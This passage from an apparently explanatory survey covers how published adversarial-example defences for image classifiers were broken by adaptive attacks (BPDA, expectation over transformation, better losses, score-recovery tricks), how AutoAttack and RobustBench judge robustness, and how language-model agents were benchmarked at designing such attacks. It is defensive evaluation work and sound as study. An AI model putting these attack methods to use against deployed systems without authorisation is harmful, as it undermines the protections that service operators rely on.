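Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits in this way and made two smaller changes to the original attack. The modified attack produced the chosen wrong class for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their own logit-based attack succeeded on every image but needed larger perturbations than on ordinary networks. The mean ℓ2 distortion for an average target rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Distillation therefore had some effect, but a distortion of 0.60 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each colour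 value by less than 3/255.

An attack that uses the logits can still fail. One version of the original attack used them but failed because it weighted them all equally. A change from −100 to −90 in a class that could not become the prediction counted as much as a change from 0 to 10 in one that could. Rescaling the logits may also help little or not at all. Dividing them did not help FGSM against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. In a 2020 defence with a new training loss, the largest logit was near 0 and the rest were near −200. Rescaling these logits lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. The defence classified an image by the nearest of several fixed centres, so Tramèr and colleagues moved the image's features directly towards each wrong centre, and accuracy fell below 0.5%.

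### Substituting a gradient on the backward pass

Other defences contain an operation with no useful slope, such as rounding pixel values. Suppose that a preprocessor g alters the image before the classifier f sees it. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇f(g(x))

where J_g(x) is the matrix of g's slopes. Rounding has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jumps, so the whole gradient is zero.

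In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner repaired such gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real preprocessor on the forward pass and uses the slopes of a smooth substitute h, chosen to resemble g, on the backward pass:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ J_h(x)ᵀ · ∇f(g(x))

Most purifiers return an image close to the one they receive, so the attacker can often choose h(x) = x. The slopes of h are then 1, and the estimate is the classifier's gradient at the purified image. For example, if g rounds to the nearest tenth, it turns a pixel value of 0.43 into 0.4, and the true slope is zero. BPDA uses the classifier's slope at 0.4 instead. If this slope points towards a brighter pixel, the attack raises the value, and at 0.46, g rounds it to 0.5.

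The forward pass has to use the real defence. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both directions, the attack became much weaker against one defence and failed completely against another. BPDA may also need more steps, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. In the defence's original evaluation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% under attack with pixel changes of up to 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 0% by replacing each jump in the encoding with a ramp when computing gradients.

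### Averaging gradients over random draws

The remedy for a random defence is the averaging over draws described earlier, known as expectation over transformation (EOT). With r standing for the defence's random choices, the slope of the average prediction is

∇ₓ Eᵣ[ fᵣ(x) ] = Eᵣ[ ∇ₓ fᵣ(x) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

where n is the number of draws at each step. One 2018 defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet image. Its creators attacked a small fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out with EOT and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an image as broken only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

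Mixup inference, a defence from 2020, blends the input with other images and averages the resulting logits. An attack on it has to do the averaging at each step. The original evaluation instead averaged the finished perturbations from several separate attacks, which left about 57% accuracy, because averaging failed attacks rarely produces a successful one. When Tramèr and colleagues backpropagated through the blending at every step, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network had without the defence.

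Attacking some defences requires both approximating gradients and averaging them over the defence's randomness. ME-Net, from 2019, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image by a method with no convenient gradient. BPDA alone reduced its accuracy to 35%, and averaging the BPDA gradients over 40 random deletions reduced it to 15%.

Purifiers that run a long loop can have gradients that vanish or explode. The attacker can then restrict the search to images that the purifier g would leave unchanged, by writing x = h(z), where g(h(z)) = h(z), and adjusting z. Athalye and colleagues did this to Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST digit with the closest image that a generator can produce. They found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the purifier would return unchanged. The real purifier is imperfect and did alter them. A second attack, using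 BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images.

### A loss that tracks success

An attack can follow a perfectly good gradient and still fail if its loss rewards the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They give the example of a 2020 defence that trains one detector per class, predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low. Its creators' attack maximised

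max over wrong classes i of hᵢ(x′)

where hᵢ is the score from detector i. Suppose that the right class scores 3 and the strongest rival scores 1. A perturbation that adds 4 to both scores raises this loss from 1 to 5 without changing the prediction. Another perturbation might raise the rival to 2.5 and lower the right class to 2. This one changes the prediction, but the loss reaches only 2.5, so the attack prefers the useless perturbation.

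Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class t in turn. They maximised the gap between its score h_t and the highest other score until t was clearly ahead, then raised h_t to get past the rejection rule. At a setting that rejected 5% of clean images, this attack lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

Detectors need particular care because standard attacks leave recognisable traces. A 2019 detector, The Odds are Odd, adds noise to the input and rejects it if the logits shift too much. PGD keeps pushing after the prediction changes and so produces unusually confident errors, while the Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the boundary, where noise easily changes the answer again. Tramèr and colleagues avoided both patterns by choosing an ordinary image x_t from another class and minimising

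‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

where z is the list of logits. The perturbed image then looks to the detector like a normal member of the wrong class. The detection rate, which the detector's creators had put at 71.4%, fell to 17%, and to zero once the attack also averaged over the noise. Averaging over the noise had achieved little in the original tests, because the attack still used the ordinary PGD loss.

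### Steps, restarts and a different search

An attack with a suitable loss can still fail if it optimises too little. One of the thirteen defences trained several networks to disagree about the less likely classes. Its creators tested it with ten PGD steps, each one tenth of the budget. Ten such steps can only just reach the edge of the budget from the original image, which leaves none to correct a poor direction. The table shows how Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, with each change added to the previous ones.

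| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second attack, starting from misclassified images | 5% |
| Repeats of the second attack | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps made no further difference, which suggests that it had converged. The second attack starts from a heavily perturbed image that the network already gets wrong, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original, so it reaches places that PGD misses. The defence's original evaluation also used several attacks, but three were close variants of PGD, so when one failed, the other two were likely to fail too.

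Trying many attacks can't prove that no better one exists. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 37% accuracy on the class detectors partly because doubling the PGD steps to 200 and adding ten restarts lowered it by only one more point. The defence was also simple and had no obvious source of gradient masking.

### Attacks that do not need gradients

If the gradients are beyond repair, the attacker can measure slopes from the outside. For a small step s in a direction v, the slope of the loss J is approximately

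( J(x + sv) − J(x − sv) ) / 2s

A larger s averages out small irregularities that make the exact gradient misleading. This helps against k-Winners-Take-All, a 2020 defence that deliberately breaks gradients. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs, for example the top 10%, and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps, and the gradient describes only how the loss changes between jumps. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope from 20,000 random perturbations at each step. Their attack reduced the accuracy of a network without adversarial training from a reported 13.1% to 0%.

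The gradient-free test of k-Winners-Take-All used perturbations transferred from another network. Such attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same architecture can still differ greatly internally. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they seldom refute a claimed accuracy below about 50%. An attack that queries the defended network directly can match a gradient attack if it runs for long enough, even if it uses only the predicted class.

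### Signs of a faulty test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five results that suggest the attack has failed rather than the defence succeeded:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** The iterative attack can take the same step and then improve on it, so it has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** The white-box attacker can run every black-box attack as well. An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding scored 80% under its creators' white-box attack but 67% under transferred perturbations.
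- **Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget.** The attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
- **Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses.** Following a useful gradient should work much better than guessing.
- **A larger budget does not increase the attack's success.** Every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget is still available.

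Defenders can misread these signs. A 2019 defence based on error-correcting codes kept nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture grey. Its creators cited the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found that the implementation applied logarithms and exponentials that should have cancelled out but instead made the gradients numerically unstable. They removed these operations, changed the loss and targeted every wrong class from five starting points. Their attack reduced accuracy at a budget of 8/255 from a reported 57% to below 5%.

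An adaptive attack that does no better than one that ignores the defence is another warning sign. The original tests of mixup inference showed this pattern on an adversarially trained network.

The five signs can reveal a flawed test of a defence, but their absence does not prove that the test was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the signs as a sufficient check, especially for defences that inject noise into the network. A defence can show none of the five signs even when most of its score comes from masked gradients.

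### Two surveys of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose white-box robustness had been claimed but not proved. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, meaning masking that results from a defence's design. Six of these failed completely, and the seventh, Defense-GAN, failed partly. Three of the seven used operations without a useful gradient, two used randomness and two used long purification loops. The seven include one method that its creators had offered only as a way to study and detect perturbations. The claims for the other two defences held up, and both were forms of adversarial training, one of them by Mądry and colleagues.

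The thirteen defences in the 2020 survey failed for more varied reasons. Tramèr and colleagues sorted their attacks by theme, and most of the defences fall under several:

| What made the new attack stronger | Defences |
|---|---|
| It attacked the full defence or a close copy of it | 7 |
| It concentrated on the components that mattered most | 6 |
| It used a different objective | 6 |
| It replaced a loss that did not track success | 5 |
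| It used a different optimiser or better settings | 5 |
| The defence had trained against a weak attack | 3 |

Simple programming choices also mattered. One detector measured distance to the decision boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to change the prediction. Its code left out the sign operation, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient, which can vary from 1 to below 10⁻⁵. The same omission weakened its creators' attack. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded on 8.5% of images with the cross-entropy loss and on more than 32% with a loss based on logits.

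Adding a defence to adversarial training can make a network less robust, for the reason given in the last row of the table. If the new component hinders the training attack, the attack finds only weak perturbations, and the network learns to handle only those. Under strong attacks at 8/255, adversarially trained networks kept 30% accuracy with thermometer encoding, 32% with ME-Net and 0.16% with k-Winners-Take-All, compared with more than 40% for adversarial training alone.

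Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how often defences fail. They did choose them before knowing the results, and they expected the class detectors to resist. An idea can still have value after the claim made for it is broken. When they removed ME-Net's preprocessor and attacked the classifier alone, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never been trained on adversarial perturbations.

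### Defences against attackers who see only scores

Masking gradients is a poor defence against an attacker who has the network's weights. If an online service reveals only the network's scores, distorting them can be a legitimate aim, provided the defender claims only that attacks will need more queries. Distorting the scores does not change the network, so all its adversarial perturbations remain.

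Score-based attacks usually try to lower the gap between the two highest scores. Square Attack, for example, changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change only if the gap falls. A 2022 defence called Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) misleads such attacks by altering the reported gap without changing the predicted class. Its linear version makes the reported gap rise as the true gap falls within each interval of gap values, so a better perturbation appears worse. Its sine version makes the reported gap rise over some stretches and fall over others as the true gap falls.

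Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, beat both versions with an attack that switches between lowering and raising the displayed gap whenever progress stops. They then proposed a defence meant to withstand this. Let L be the true gap, b the largest multiple of τ that does not exceed L, and d = L − b. The service displays one of two values:

b + hτ + (1 − h)d, or b + hτ − hd

The choice depends on d and alternates over narrow ranges of it. With the paper's settings, τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true gap of 4 appears as 0.6, 3.5 as 0.75 and 3.4 as 4.18. An attacker who has reached a true gap of 4 sees every improvement as a setback until the predicted class changes. Honest users also see the distortion. With two classes, a true gap of 4 gives a displayed confidence of 65% instead of 98%.

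They tested several versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly, with 2,500 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. These are the accuracies for a WideResNet-50:

| Version of the attack | No defence | AAA, sine | AAA, linear | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Switches direction when stuck | 5.9% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
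| Accepts worse candidates half the time | 36.4% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Accepts fewer worse candidates over time | 58.1% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

The 60.9% accuracy that Fu and colleagues treat as the worst case for their defence mainly reflects a weak attack, because the same attack leaves a network with no defence at 58.1% accuracy.

A stronger adaptive attack would use the formulas to recover the true gap from the displayed one, which is possible for an attacker who knows τ and h. Fu and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot tell which of the two values the service has displayed, but within each interval the first is never below b + hτ and the second is never above it. For example, a displayed gap of 0.6 is below 1.8, so it must come from the second formula, and the true gap is (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4. Standard Square Attack, which left the undefended network with 1.6%, could then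 run on the recovered gaps as if the defence were absent. None of the tested attacks recovers the true gap in this way. The defender could keep τ and h secret, but an attacker could probably estimate these two fixed numbers from the jumps in the displayed gap.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, choose the distortion separately for each input. Let f be the gap between the two highest true probabilities and f̃ the gap that the service displays. Their defence looks for displayed probabilities ỹ that minimise

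∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x), subject to ‖y − ỹ‖₁ ≤ 0.5

where y holds the true probabilities. The aim is to make the slope that an attacker infers point away from the true one. The method keeps the predicted class and adds about 15% to the running time. With 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, it cut the success rate of Square Attack from 99.4% to 30.7% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 97.9% to 33.8% on an ImageNet vision transformer.

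The displayed probabilities are distorted more than the formula implies. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they differed from the true ones by 0.58 on average and by up to 1.25, probably because the method rescales and adjusts them after the optimisation. The defence misdirects the attacker less than intended. During attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the displayed and true slopes was 25 to 28 degrees, and a small step at 28 degrees from the best direction still achieves 88% of the possible decrease. So something else probably contributes to the protection, perhaps jumps in the displayed scores between neighbouring images.

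Javeri and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer. The first averages ten outputs for each query and succeeded on 24.0% of images. Averaging only uses up queries here, because the defence always gives the same output for the same image. The second attack reverses direction when it gets stuck and succeeded on 30.1% of images, which they report as the worst case. That is still lower than the 40.5% for AAA.

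Javeri and colleagues do not state the norm for these tests. The results for AAA suggest that it is ℓ∞, because averaging lowered the attack's success against AAA from 26.7% in the ordinary ℓ∞ test to 21.9%, as one would expect from wasted queries. If so, both adaptive attacks were weaker than ordinary Square Attack, which had already succeeded on 33.8% of images. The defence would still be ahead of AAA, but nobody would yet have tested it with an adaptive attack stronger than the ordinary one.

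Neither 2026 defence changes the predicted class, so an attacker who ignores the scores and uses only the class is attacking the original network. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to stop such attacks. Attacks that use only the class usually need more queries than attacks that use scores, so a defence that distorts scores can at most force the attacker to make those extra queries. A service whose users don't need scores could get the same protection by returning only the class.

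## How to read a robustness score

Readers can rarely attack a defence again, so they have to interpret its published robustness score from how it was measured. Most current scores for image networks come from AutoAttack, and many appear on the RobustBench leaderboard, which accepts only certain kinds of defence.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

To avoid the poor step sizes and misleading losses that can make PGD fail, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* fixes every setting in advance and combines four attacks:

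- AutoPGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps
- AutoPGD on a rescaled logit gap, with 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, also with nine target classes
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and gets 5,000 queries per image

AutoPGD starts with steps twice as large as the budget, so it can cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, the first after 22 of the 100 steps, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if either fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or it has stopped finding better points.

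The rescaled logit gap is

(right class's logit − highest rival's logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

With logits of 5, 3 and 1, this ratio is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 still gives 0.5, so a defence can't weaken this attack by inflating its logits, as defensive distillation did with attacks that used cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack uses a version that targets one chosen wrong class and has a slightly different denominator.

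The attacks need to be different because each one fails badly on some network. The table gives accuracy under each attack for four CIFAR-10 networks at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The second network uses a 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang, the third uses a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues, and the fourth uses k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer.

| Network | Clean | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, rescaled gap | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
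|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack on the third network would have reported 89% robust accuracy when the true figure was 0%. FAB changed none of the correct answers on the fourth network. AutoPGD on the rescaled gap was the most dependable of the four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best one across 49 networks.

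AutoAttack lowered 13 of the 49 published scores by more than 10 points, and eight of those by more than 30. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimal test for any new defence but do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

### Combining attacks image by image

An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attack A breaks 350 of them, and attack B breaks 330, including 200 that A also breaks. Together, the attacks break 350 + 330 − 200 = 480 different images. That leaves 420, so robust accuracy is 420/1,000 = 42%.

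The score would be 55% under attack A alone and 57% under attack B alone. Averaging the two gives 56%, which is higher than the score under the better attack and doesn't correspond to any possible attacker. If a paper gives only the separate scores, a reader can't work out the right figure, which would be 55% if A had broken every image that B did and 22% if the two attacks had broken entirely different images.

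The second row of the table above shows the same effect in a real network. Robust accuracy is 29.10% under FAB alone but 26.93% under the four attacks together, because they succeed on partly different images. AutoAttack saves computation by running each attack only on the images that the previous attacks failed to get misclassified.

Scores from other attacks are harder to judge, and the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD usually stops making progress after a few steps, however many it runs. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which gives every attack the same number of forward and backward passes and keeps the best perturbation found at any point. It compares each attack's curve of accuracy against perturbation size with the lowest curve that any of the attacks achieved. An attack whose curve is far above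 the lowest one makes defences look more robust than they are.

The precision of a robustness score also depends on the number of test images. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images, 1.6 with 1,000 and 5 with 100. A one-point lead can therefore be meaningful on the full CIFAR-10 test set, but it is very weak evidence when a slow purifier is tested on a few hundred images.

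### What RobustBench accepts

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, restrict the leaderboard to defences that a standard attack can test fairly. An entry has to meet three conditions:

| Rule | Reason | Examples of excluded defences |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero | Gradient attacks get no signal, and substitute gradients have to suit the particular defence | Thermometer encoding |
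| The same input always gives the same output | Random gradients weaken standard attacks, and robust accuracy itself needs a different definition | Randomized smoothing, networks with random noise, DiffPure |
| Prediction does not involve an optimisation loop | Backpropagating through the loop is very difficult or takes too much computation | Defense-GAN |

The rules exclude defences that are hard to test, including some that work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and make certificates possible, and they offer to relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists. The project's description on PyPI, the public index of Python software, warns that the excluded types of defence often only hinder attacks, but it makes an exception for those with concrete guarantees.

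AutoAttack can still be run on defences it was not designed to test, such as those that use randomness or run a loop at prediction time. DiffPure's original score was obtained this way and proved too high. AutoAttack now displays a warning when it detects such a defence. A paper that reports an AutoAttack score for a random or looping defence also needs to report results from an adaptive attack.

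Following the rules does not guarantee a reliable score either. k-Winners-Take-All breaks none of them, and its creators reported 52.4% for the network in the table. Accuracy fell to 18.50% under AutoAttack, and to 7.40% when Square Attack was run from 30 random starts instead of one. Because of this case, AutoAttack also warns the user if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, which is a possible sign of gradient masking.

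RobustBench's maintainers run the evaluation themselves and require a public paper and a copy of the trained network. They mark a score as unverified if the defence's creators ran AutoAttack but have not supplied the network. The leaderboard also shows whether a network used extra training data and lists the lowest accuracy found by any attack, which is the better estimate of robustness when it differs from the AutoAttack score.

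The age of a score also matters. Researchers have tested new attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues for years. When Croce and colleagues wrote, the best attack on it led the second best by only 0.03 points. Researchers have tried far fewer attacks on a new defence with the same AutoAttack score.

When the certified lower bound is close to the accuracy under attack, the true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. One MNIST network in the AutoAttack study, trained for certification, scored 93.96% under attack at ε = 0.3 and had a verified accuracy of 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy must lie within that 0.64-point range. Gaps this small are rare, especially for networks that were not trained for certification.

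### What the average leaves out

Robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 counts an image as a failure whether the attack needs a perturbation of 1/255 or 8/255 to make the network misclassify it. Two networks can therefore both score 50% even if most of one network's failures occur by 2/255 and most of the other's occur only near 8/255. A plot of accuracy against perturbation limit shows this difference, as long as every point comes from the same strong attack.

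The average also combines classes of very different difficulty, such as automobiles and cats. Croce and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy usually have smaller relative differences between classes, but that the training method matters too. MART gave noticeably more uneven results across classes than other methods with similar average robustness. In networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, but not in those trained for ℓ2 robustness, the "deer" class lost far more accuracy under attack than its clean accuracy would suggest.

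A network with high robust accuracy can still give unreliable probabilities. The expected calibration error measures the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. It was 4% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but averaged 21% for the ℓ∞-robust networks and reached 70% for the worst of them. Most of the robust networks were underconfident. Rescaling their logits after training greatly reduced the error but did not remove it, so an application that uses the probabilities needs a separate calibration check.

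### Auditing with mislabelled images

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, try to expose the weak cases that an average hides. They borrow a method from privacy research, in which auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, in the training data and test how the model treats them. Their main audit uses a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a reference network, and for each training image it classifies correctly, compute (logit gap) − ε‖g‖₁, where g is the difference between the two logits' gradients. This is the gap that the linear formula predicts after the worst perturbation.
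2. Take the 500 images with the lowest values, 1% of the training set, and change each label to the reference network's second choice. The pixels stay the same.
3. Train a new network on the altered data, using the defence under test.
4. Find the canaries to which this network gives the false label. Run 20 steps of PGD towards the original label, and count an image as recovered if the network then predicts its true class.

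The results with 1% canaries at 8/255 look alarming beside the success rate of an ordinary attack on correctly classified test images. The last column, calculated from the others, uses all 500 canaries as the base:

| Training | Ordinary attack success | Canaries given the false label | Recovered, share of those | Recovered, share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% | 61.4% |
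| MART | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% | 71.4% |
| TRADES | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% | 63.0% |

For adversarial training, 61.13% of the canaries with the false label had already recovered by 4/255. The recovery rate stayed between 88% and 91% across three training runs. Jung and Szyller conclude that the audit reveals systematic weaknesses that standard evaluation misses and distinguishes between defences with similar robust accuracy.

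The comparison doesn't support the first conclusion. Recovery moves a prediction from a wrong answer to the right one, which is the reverse of an ordinary attack. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", the network still learns from thousands of correctly labelled cats to call similar pictures cats. The false label may hold only in a small pocket around the canary, and we would hope that a robust network has a short way out of it. The audit also chose these images because they lay close to a boundary, while the ordinary attack was tested on a cross-section of the test set.

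In a control experiment that supports this reading, Jung and Szyller matched each canary with an unaltered training image of the same class and a similar value in step 1. The network classified 119 of these 500 images as the reference network's second choice, although their labels were correct. The attack moved 118 of the 119 (99.16%) back to the true class, with a smaller mean perturbation than the canaries needed (2.82/255 against 3.87/255). A high recovery rate therefore doesn't require false labels, and the canaries were somewhat harder to recover than ordinary mistakes.

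In another experiment, showing the network each canary ten times per pass instead of once made it learn the false labels better, but recovery fell from 65.60% to 35.88%. So a high recovery rate partly means that the network has barely learned the false label. This also weakens the comparison between defences. Adversarial training leads TRADES by 27 points in recovery among canaries with the false label, but the two are almost level across all 500 canaries.

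The audit confirms that the linear formula can pick out fragile images, since the network misclassified almost a quarter of the controls without any perturbation. A better test of hidden weakness would be to run an ordinary attack on the controls that the network classifies correctly and compare its success rate with the average. The test should also use AutoAttack, because the audit measured both success rates with 20-step PGD.

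In the audit of certified models, no canary recovered within a positive certified radius, as a valid certificate requires. With randomized smoothing at σ = 0.25, the mean certified radius was 0.449 for regular images and 0.061 for canaries. With CROWN-IBP, the mean radius in the ℓ∞ norm was 0.0459 for regular images and 0.0090 for canaries, and about 4.6% of the canaries had a radius of zero. The small radii for canaries don't clearly indicate weakness. A certificate for a canary guarantees that a false answer is stable, so a large radius would be worse.

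### Robust in one norm, fragile in another

A robustness score for one norm is weak evidence of robustness under others. In the linear approximation, the logit gap can fall by at most the budget times the sum of the absolute slopes for ℓ∞, the Euclidean length of the slope vector for ℓ2, and the largest absolute slope for ℓ1, where the budget limits the total change.

Consider two networks with a logit gap of 4 at a CIFAR-10 image. Their absolute slopes both add up to 100, but one network spreads them evenly over all 3,072 values and the other has slopes of size 1 at just 100 values:

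| Attacker's budget | Fall in the gap, even slopes | Fall in the gap, concentrated slopes |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.9 | 5.0 |
| ℓ1, 10 | 0.3 | 10.0 |

Both predictions survive the ℓ∞ attack, but the second network fails under the other two. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations limits the sum of the slopes but doesn't control how they are distributed. The ℓ1 attacker can change ten values from black to white, whereas ℓ∞ training never changes any value by more than 8/255.

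Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes an open-source framework that automates tests in several norms. On ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points below the ℓ∞ score, and accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. The ℓ1 attack was the most damaging for the networks whose profiles the paper shows. (The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case, but the detailed results put that gap at 11.2.)

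The size of such a drop depends on the budget for each norm, because a large enough budget defeats any network. The lowest of several norm scores also understates the damage from an attacker who can choose the norm separately for each image. To measure that damage, the evaluator has to count every image that fails in at least one norm, as with attacks A and B.

Auto-ART also screens networks before the main attacks. Its Robustness Diagnostic Index compares how far apart the classes lie in the network's last hidden layer with how widely each class spreads:

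(distance between class centres − average distance to own centre) / distance between class centres

Calculating the index takes 3 to 12 seconds, compared with 18 to 90 minutes for AutoAttack. The two methods ranked the ten networks similarly, with more than 90% of pairs in the same order, but all ten had been trained for robustness. A network without that training can also separate clean images into tight, distant clusters and still have 0% robust accuracy, so a high index is no evidence that an unfamiliar defence works.

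The screen for gradient masking is less convincing. It raises a warning when the average length of the loss gradient exceeds 0.1, but masking often makes gradients vanish, as in defensive distillation. The two networks it flagged were the two least robust. In AutoAttack's separate results for the weaker one, which was trained with a single attack step, the gradient-free Square Attack was less effective than the best gradient attack, leaving 53.3% accuracy compared with 43.2%. Talluri reports that the full screen detects 92% of 12 known cases of masking, but chose the threshold on those same cases.

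### Automated attackers

If software could design adaptive attacks, a defence could be tested without waiting for an expert to take an interest in it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents built on large language models can design such attacks. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must perturb the images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

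The first version of *AutoAdvExBench* describes two groups of defences. One contains 51 implementations from real research projects, and the other contains 24 defences rewritten as clear exercises for a course. The final results show a large gap between them:

| Attacker | Exercise defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
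| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The agent works through four tasks: run the defence, make it differentiable, carry out FGSM, and extend the attack to PGD. In the first version, the agent that did best on real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and completed these tasks for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively. For the other 20, it never got a working copy of the model in the required form. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents called functions that did not exist in that version.

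A defence may survive such an agent only because its code is awkward. A successful attack is stronger evidence, but Carlini and colleagues warn that it is not conclusive, since they may have simplified a defence or used poor settings. The threshold also mixes broken defences with merely weak ones. The network of Mądry and colleagues would narrowly pass, because its accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.0%, just above half its clean accuracy (43.6%).

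These scores come from models released by mid-2025, so they probably understate what current agents can do. In the first version, attacking one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, cheap enough to repeat for every newly proposed defence. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 existing methods, and argues that any new defence should at least withstand this kind of testing.

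### A checklist for claims

- If the claim is a robust accuracy, look for the norm, the budget, the number of images and a worst case taken image by image. Check whether AutoAttack gave any warnings.
- If the claim is that one defence beats another, compare networks with the same architecture, training data and attack. The lead should be larger than the sampling error.
- If the defence is random, contains a loop or blocks gradients, disregard a standard AutoAttack score unless an adaptive attack on the whole system supports it.
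- If the claim is a certificate, look for the share of images that are both correct and certified, with the radius, norm and failure rate.
- If the claim is general robustness, ask for results in other norms, at several budgets and for the worst class.
- If the claim is that a defence survived an audit or an automated attacker, find out which images the test used and whether the attack ever had working gradients.
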